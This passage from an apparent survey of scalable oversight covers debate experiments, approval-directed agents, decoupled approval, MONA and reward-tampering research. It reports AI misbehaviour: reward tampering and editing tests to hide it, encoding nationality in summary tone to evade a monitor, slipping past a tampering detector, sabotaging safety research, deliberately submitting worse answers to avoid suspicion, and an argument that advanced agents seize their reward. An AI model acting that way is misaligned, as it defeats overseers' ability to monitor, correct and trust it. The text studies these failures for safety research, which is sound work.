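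*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers the case where people are wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions and nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting Bob choose up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions and replace the human's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only if her argument would hold no matter which answers, up to that fraction, were wrong.

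The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters trained to win could steer half of their debates into that 1%. Conversely, a commenter on the post observed that any single topic is a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to replace every answer that matters to the debate.

Occasional misjudgments can also do disproportionate harm during training. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for any constant $d$ above 1, some problems take $d$ mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes if the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, the learner's error rate can settle at the rate of wrong labels. Debaters see only verdicts, so their error rate can stay much higher than the judge's.

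### Experiments on judges' accuracy

The best-known early test gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges and weaker language models questions about science-fiction stories that neither could read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the stories, argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Human judges were more accurate than model judges.

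In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added a baseline in which the judge answers alone, and extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from showing judges useful passages.

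The choice of baseline matters too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time, although a model free to choose its answer would often do better. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), call the comparison incorrect. They propose measuring how much better an agent scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If judges believe the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29.

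Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the consultant defend its own answer. In their version of debate, a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. For three of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. For the other two, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Rebuttals after the first critique brought no measurable further gain. Elasky and colleagues treat their account of when debate helps as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

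In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, saw copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue, and chose again. The researchers also tested language models as judges.

| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
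|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% they would get by guessing and ended not far above it. Chance could explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 but not the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model. Weighted voting, which counts confident judges more, raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable, since on panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority after the debate gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lies are harder to defend, although they observed this in discussion among judges after the debaters had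 finished.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion more directly. Their 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, one side used a technique, such as jargon, padding or fallacious reasoning, meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Despite the opponent's presence, this moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

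The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models. They also left the opponent's speeches as written for the unmanipulated version, so the opponent couldn't point out the manipulation. Trained debaters might rebut it, or both sides might use it and roughly cancel its effect.

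### Training against a fixed judge

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the fraction of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining fraction.

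The baseline model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy over the baseline, because a designer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

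This result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

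### Retraining the judge

A designer could instead retrain the judge on past debates, so that it learns to see through the debaters' tactics. *AI safety via debate* reports an experiment in which the judge, a classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a similar experiment in which the judge sees four of an image's 36 squares, and adds a version in which a consultant chooses all four.

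A stronger consultant found squares that made the wrong answer look right to a frozen judge. At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points across six sets of images. The advantage disappeared when the judge trained on the games it was judging, and both methods reached about 94% on handwritten digits. In this setting, the opponent had mainly kept the first agent from choosing squares that fooled a judge that hadn't trained on the games. Images this simple may give an opponent little to expose, so debate could still help a trained judge on harder questions.

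The judge in that experiment learned from the true labels, which designers lack for the questions where they most need debate. They could instead train a judge to predict human verdicts. *AI safety via debate* suggests having such a model judge most of the debates to save people's time. Like any reward model, it would also learn people's mistakes, including the official's prejudice in favour of coaches.

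Retraining also connects one debate to the next. The two rewards always add up to the same amount, so a system that plays both sides equally often can't raise its total by making the judge more generous, as a single system trained on ratings might. But if a debater always plays the critic and its training objective counts later debates, it could gain by making the judge suspicious of every proposal, even if that lost it the current debate.

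## Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent's objective includes nothing that happens after its present action, whereas a debater's training objective may include later debates. Paul Christiano, who also worked on debate and amplification, proposed the design in 2014.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

*Abstract approval-direction* (Christiano, 2015) describes an agent whose only goal is to pick the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is how good the human overseer would consider that action after reflection.

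A goal-directed travel assistant looks for a chain of actions that ends with a satisfied user. An approval-directed one considers only the options for its next action, such as asking about dates, comparing trains or buying a ticket, and predicts how the user would rate each. The user would rate asking about dates highly because they can see it will help with the booking. The assistant can therefore complete a long task one approved step at a time, but the planning comes from the user's ratings.

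Christiano hoped that approval direction would make mistakes less dangerous. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. An approval-directed agent accepts a change to its own design whenever the overseer would approve of it. The drawback is that an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer. In chess, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

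The ratings also need a sensible scale. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives a fatal crossing −1,000 and a needless detour 0.9, crossing averages about −9 and the detour about 0.9, so the agent takes the detour.

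The target is the overseer's considered judgment of each action. As with other myopic designs, the agent can change that judgment as a side effect, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Predicted approval and received approval

Christiano's definition uses what the overseer *would* say about a possible action, whereas most training uses a rating given after the action, which the action can raise. For example, a user would reject a plan to hide the error message from a failed booking, but might give the assistant a good rating if it had already hidden the message. An agent that maximises the later rating therefore hides the error, while an approval-directed agent shows it.

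A prediction of approval is no more reliable than the judgments it is learned from, so the assistant needs to learn from judgments that the action being evaluated could not have affected.

An agent can get approval scores for its actions by describing each one to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call this scheme impractical, since a person would have to answer before every step, but they use it to explain their own in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

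### Why some assumption about the corruption is necessary

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no method can learn from feedback that could be wrong in arbitrary ways. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would in the same world.

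The proof pairs every world with a second one in which a state's true reward is $1 - R(s)$ instead of $R(s)$. The second world's corruption function cancels this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t - G$ in the second.

Let $M$ be the most that any policy could earn in the first world and $m$ the least. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror world is then $t - m$, and the agent's two regrets are

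$$M - G \qquad \text{and} \qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $\tfrac12(M - m)$ or more. The worst policy in the first world has a regret of $M - m$. Taking the first world to be the one where $M - m$ is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Perhaps that reading is false and the robot should bake cakes instead, but if any corruption is possible, the reward it observes for baking cakes could be the false one. The authors do not find the result surprising, because unrestricted corruption breaks every connection between observed and true reward. Any positive result therefore has to assume some limit on the corruption.

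An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true ones could still do almost as badly as possible, even if only a few states are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With ten states that might be corrupt, it could lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. This is because the agent can learn about a state's reward only from that state, so nothing contradicts a high reward observed in a corrupt one.

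Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback the agent receives there. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states corrupted the feedback. An ordinary learner gets feedback only about the state it is in. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can't rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

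If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct. This works when a faulty sensor distorts everything the agent observes from one state, but not when a supervisor misjudges the same state wherever the agent asks about it.

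### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues applied decoupling to approval. At each step, their method does the following:

1. It draws an action $a$ from the agent's policy, and the agent carries it out.
2. It draws a second action $k$ from the same policy, independently of the first, and asks the overseer how good $k$ would be in the present state $s$.
3. It uses the answer to make $k$ more or less likely in future.

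If $k$ were always the same as $a$, this would be ordinary training on approval.

They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the answer whatever the question was. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the overseer's true approval of $k$ and $s'$ is the state that results from $a$, the agent receives

$$\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

The offset $c_{s'}$ may depend on what the agent did but not on what it asked about.

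The method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the feedback. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

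The key step is to split the last term into a product of two averages, which is valid only because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The second of these averages is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Adding the same amount to every rating pushes up the probability of every action, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so these pushes cancel on average and leave the update that honest feedback would have produced. In ordinary training the offset does not cancel, because it is large exactly when the agent is learning about the action that caused it.

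The overseer doesn't need to recognise tampering for this to work. But the approval has to be accurate enough that taking the most approved action at every step also produces the best long-run result.

### A button that adds five

Suppose the assistant can either do useful work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 5 to the feedback it receives. Ordinary training scores work at 1 and pressing the button at 5, so the assistant learns to press the button.

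Suppose the feedback is decoupled and the assistant presses the button on a share $p$ of steps. Questions about work then receive $1 + 5p$ on average and questions about the button receive $5p$, so work is ahead by 1 for every value of $p$.

The result changes if the 5 is added only to feedback about the button. Work then scores 1 and the button scores $5p$, so the button scores higher whenever $p$ is more than one fifth.

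| Share of steps on which the assistant presses the button | Work, if all feedback rises | Button, if all feedback rises | Work, if only the button's rises | Button, if only the button's rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

In the second case, if the assistant initially presses the button less than one fifth of the time, training makes presses rarer, which further lowers the score for pressing it. If it starts above one fifth, training makes presses more common until the assistant does little else. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and accept that many real settings will contain them. They suspect that the guarantee could still hold if these actions are rare enough at every step, but they have not proved it.

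How well decoupling works with people depends largely on the kind of influence. A joke that puts the user in a good mood may raise all of their ratings by about the same amount, and decoupling cancels that. A speech in praise of legroom raises only the ratings of comfortable flights. Persuasion is usually about something in particular, so it is more like the speech than the joke.

### Experiments with feedback the agent can move

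*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no secure channel for feedback. Each reward is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor. Pushing one block changes the agent's next reward, and pushing the other changes every later reward too. In the paper's personal assistant example, the blocks stand for the user, and the true reward reflects what the user wanted before any manipulation. By definition, then, the user's earlier preferences count rather than the later ones.

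Uesato and colleagues tested their method there on a task in which the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking the large apple ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
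|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent with nothing to gain disturbs the blocks by accident, and the better decoupled agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, though. The approval agents looked only one step ahead, so they tampered with the blocks only when they came across them while collecting apples. Looking one step ahead would help less in a task where the best route always passes the blocks, or where a single action, such as "tidy up my accounts", could involve a long series of smaller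 acts.

The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But the agent trained against it with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

In these experiments, a network trained on the true rewards provided the approval, so the results test the algorithm but not whether people could provide such approval. Decoupling may make approval harder for people to provide, because the overseer has to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

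### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version of approval direction for language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the present reward and all the later ones. MONA trains the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ only on

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may look as far ahead as they like but must not base the estimate on what actually happens afterwards.

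A proof using a causal influence diagram shows that an approval-directed agent has an incentive to control the present state and its present rewards, but not any later state or reward. The agent could still gain by making a rater think that its present action will turn out well, but not by taking an early step whose only benefit is to make a later evaluation easier to fool.

They looked for multi-step cheating of this kind in three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that was rewarded for passing them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, sometimes all with the same answer, followed by a program that did little more than pass them. It received high rewards, but its programs did badly on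 a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same ratings but did not let the program's reward influence the test-writing step, and the model wrote better programs despite receiving lower rewards.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but scored higher than any model could without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it wrote that the margin was extremely low.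 When the researchers switched the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the switch made little difference to its accuracy.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

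The third task is a small grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Heath (2026) checked the original team's released results for neural-network agents in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

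### Where the approval comes from

That near-perfect result used approval computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, a fully myopic agent performed the task less reliably, but they still found a somewhat longer horizon at which an agent did well without cheating.

The problem returns when approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, approval of each summary depended on the decision that a separate, frozen model made from it. The agent again encoded nationality in the tone, and the frozen model responded to it. The agent could therefore steer a later decision even though it had no future self to coordinate with.

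They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on results. In the most cautious version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task alone, so a user who would never plan a trip around a rail pass would reject buying one. In the version they expect to be right most often, the overseer judges how useful the step will be if the assistant continues the task, so a user who can follow the reasoning may approve the pass. In the version that depends most on results, the overseer waits for the final result and scores every step by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

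Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The result suggests that a good source of approval is harder to build than the rest of the method.

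### How much the overseer must foresee

An agent that depends on an overseer's foresight will miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that leading players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn.

The approver's judgement limits the agent less than it might seem to, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. If the approval equals the value of continuing with some expert's policy, an agent that maximises the approval-based objective provably does at least as well as that expert. It can do better by choosing steps that the expert would rate highly but would not have thought of. If the approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible policy, the agent's policy is also the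 best possible. Both proofs assume that the approver knows these values exactly, and most of the difficulty is in knowing them.

An overseer can also recover from some errors. If the overseer approves a click that leads to the wrong page, they can approve going back at the next step. But this won't help if the approved step buys a non-refundable ticket or causes harm that only becomes visible much later.

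Helpers can extend the overseer's foresight, as in amplification or debate, but the overseer then has to trust the helpers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on the loan task. Traders might notice the hint about nationality in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up without telling anyone why, so the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it.

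### Persuasion within a single step

MONA does not prevent actions that immediately earn undeserved approval. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. In their programming task, the model could also have cheated in one step by writing a program that just listed the expected answers. Experiments with simulated users suggest that this gap matters, since models that Williams and colleagues trained over only one or two steps learned to identify and exploit susceptible users.

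Decoupling helps little with a chatbot. It protects feedback from the effects of an action the agent has carried out, on the assumption that asking about an action is harmless. But if the action is a message, the overseer has to read it to rate it, so the message can persuade the overseer even when the agent only asks about it.

Shorter steps give the agent less opportunity to mislead its overseers with each action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that overseers can judge accurately, as long as it is well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. This is easy to arrange for a search query. For a highly capable system that writes to people, even one paragraph might be too large a step, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how short the steps would have to be.

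They also stress that removing an incentive does not guarantee how a policy will behave. An agent could carry out the first half of a long scheme because that half happens to earn approval on its own, or it could have acquired aims elsewhere in training.

### Pressure to train on outcomes

Ordinary training directly maximises the total reward a developer measures, so MONA will almost always score lower on that measure. In the programming task, a developer without the separate tests would have preferred the model that cheated. Companies that compete on measured performance have a reason to train on outcomes even where this makes the product worse.

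Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect most cheating and repair the reward. They proposed it for stronger systems that might cheat without people noticing. In one of their examples, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware. A scanner for malicious code catches it, but if ordinary training continues against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives an agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer.

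This makes it hard to persuade developers to use MONA. When they can see that long-horizon training is causing problems, they already have reasons to shorten the horizon or fix the reward. When they can't, they can measure the performance lost by using MONA but not the failures it prevents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adopting it early where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They tested language models only on two-step tasks, so their results don't show how much performance a developer would give up on a project with hundreds of steps.

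## Whether trained systems act on the incentive

The diagrams and theorems describe an agent that does whatever earns it the most reward. Training adjusts a network in response to what it has tried, and the resulting network may not behave like that agent. Two works from 2022 present opposing views on whether it would.

### An argument that advanced agents will take over their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study an idealised agent that plans in an unfamiliar environment and has to learn its goal from what it observes. They argue from six premises that it will take control of its own reward:

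1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers meant over the goal of receiving the signal itself.
4. Testing which of these goals is the right one costs little, whichever it turns out to be.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
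6. An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's summary for general readers in The Conversation, illustrates the first four with a box that displays a number. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. At first the agent can't tell whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera reads, so it puts a piece of paper with another number in front of the lens. The reward matches the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera reads.

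The travel assistant could run the same test by writing its own rating into the file. Suppose it has a thousand errands left, averages 8 for honest work, and assigns a 10% chance to the stored number being what counts. The test loses 8 points on one errand if the stored number doesn't count, and gains about 2,000 points if it does, because the assistant can then collect 10 every time. The expected gain is 200 and the expected loss is 7.2, and the test would be worth running at any probability above about 0.4%. The calculation changes if the user would notice and switch the assistant off, because the fourth premise then fails.

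The last two premises are that people will try to stop the agent from controlling its reward, and that the agent will try to make its control more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

A designer has most control over the third premise. It doesn't hold for a direct learner, because that learner treats ratings only as evidence of what the user wants, though it still depends on its designer's model of how ratings arise. The argument also starts from an agent that already pursues whatever it takes its reward to indicate, and doesn't show that training a neural network produces such an agent.

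### An argument that reward does not become the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, holds that it generally doesn't. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world, such as PPO and REINFORCE. In their simplest form, these change the network's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta \propto R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

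The reward $R$ sets the size of the change. If $R$ is high, training strengthens whatever computations led the network to take action $a$ in situation $s$. The formula doesn't require the network to represent $R$ or pursue it as a goal. An assistant rewarded for good bookings may therefore learn to make good bookings without learning to seek reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer only if it would give up the pizza to get the reward.

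On this account, whether a system learns to tamper depends heavily on exploration. If an assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance of editing its rating on any errand, it has a 0.1% chance of ever trying during training on a million errands. Training can't directly strengthen an act that never occurs. In the REALab simulation, by contrast, agents collecting apples came across the blocks that stored their reward, and ordinary training then taught them to tamper with the blocks.

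As Cohen and colleagues assume in their first premise, an advanced agent could think of editing the file without ever having tried it. But it would still need a reason to do it. If training had made it care about good trips, it could foresee that the edit would bring a high reward and still choose not to make it, much as a person can decline a drug they expect to enjoy. It might even avoid the edit because the resulting reward would train it to care about something else.

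There are two good replies to Turner. The first is that some systems do search for actions with high predicted reward, as AlphaZero does when it looks ahead in a board game, so it is natural to call reward their target. A note Turner added in 2023 restricts the essay to the model-free setting. The second reply applies within that setting. Language models learn about graders and training from text, and working out what a grader rewards helps them score well on thousands of different tasks, so training could strengthen that habit like any other. Højmark and colleagues expect this to happen more as developers scale up reinforcement learning, and ordinary training can't correct it as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

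Turner's account of how training works is compatible with a network that pursues reward, but it removes the presumption that training must produce one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Incentives that come from the rest of the training set-up

Even if the training objective ignores the future, another part of the training process may take it into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does act on it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

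They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

An agent that defects gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation stands for any behaviour that gives up present reward to make later rewards easier to earn, such as changing a user's tastes. An agent trained only on its present reward should defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure.

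Simple learners nearly always passed. Later experiments added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its present reward, but learners that had been cooperating scored higher at each comparison, so the process copied them. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the learners often cooperated. Population-based training had the same effect in a prediction task, where a worse forecast than necessary made a later quantity easier to predict.

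A longer horizon only partly explained the result, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward. This correlation could mislead Q-learning even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, an agent set to ignore the future still cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

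Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It brought cooperation close to the level of the simple learners in most settings, but it did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests faster and further. In that simulation, showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment shows that a training method can speed up such a shift but does not measure how large the shift would be among real readers.

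A myopic design therefore requires the whole development process to be myopic. Suppose a company trains each version of the travel assistant on ratings of single errands, then keeps whichever version has the most loyal users after six months. The second step selects for versions that slowly change users' tastes, an effect the first step ignores. This can happen even if no version plans those changes or represents reward at all.

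### From flattery to editing the reward

The first well-known test of whether small kinds of gaming lead to larger ones in a language model was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks where it could score well without doing the job properly. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the last task, which they never trained on, the model had access to the code that computed its reward.

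After the full series, the model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). In seven of these it also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

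The result showed that the model could tamper, and that past rewards for gaming could make it slightly more inclined to. Both sides can cite this result. The model sometimes tampered even though training had never rewarded tampering, so reinforcement of specific acts does not fully explain its behavior. But it could have tampered in every trial and did so in less than 1% of them, which makes it very different from the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe.

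A tampering rate of 0.14% matters more during training than in a single conversation. If tampering worked, a model that started at this rate would tamper more than a hundred times in a training run of 100,000 episodes, and each success would make tampering more common. The exploration barrier in Turner's account would no longer offer much protection.

### Cheating in production training

Denison and colleagues built their tasks for their study. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues instead used coding environments from Anthropic's real training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in documents or in its prompt, and trained it on environments where cheating was possible.

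The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials, which would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while concealing its aims. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

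The most informative result for this dispute is that when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model's wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, even though it still cheated more than 99% of the time. The exploits and rewards were the same with or without those instructions, so the reward alone did not determine what kind of model resulted. This fits Turner's account better than one in which every successful learner comes to want reward. However, the model's sabotage is consistent with an agent protecting its reward, although the study does not establish that this was the model's reason.

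The researchers supplied the model with knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would find the exploits unaided. The results still show that the disposition can spread well beyond the tasks that created it.

### Reports from 2026

By 2026, developers were checking their main models for such behaviour and publishing cases of it. For example, the alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task but not its purpose).

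Højmark and colleagues collect examples from other developers' models. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. A version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

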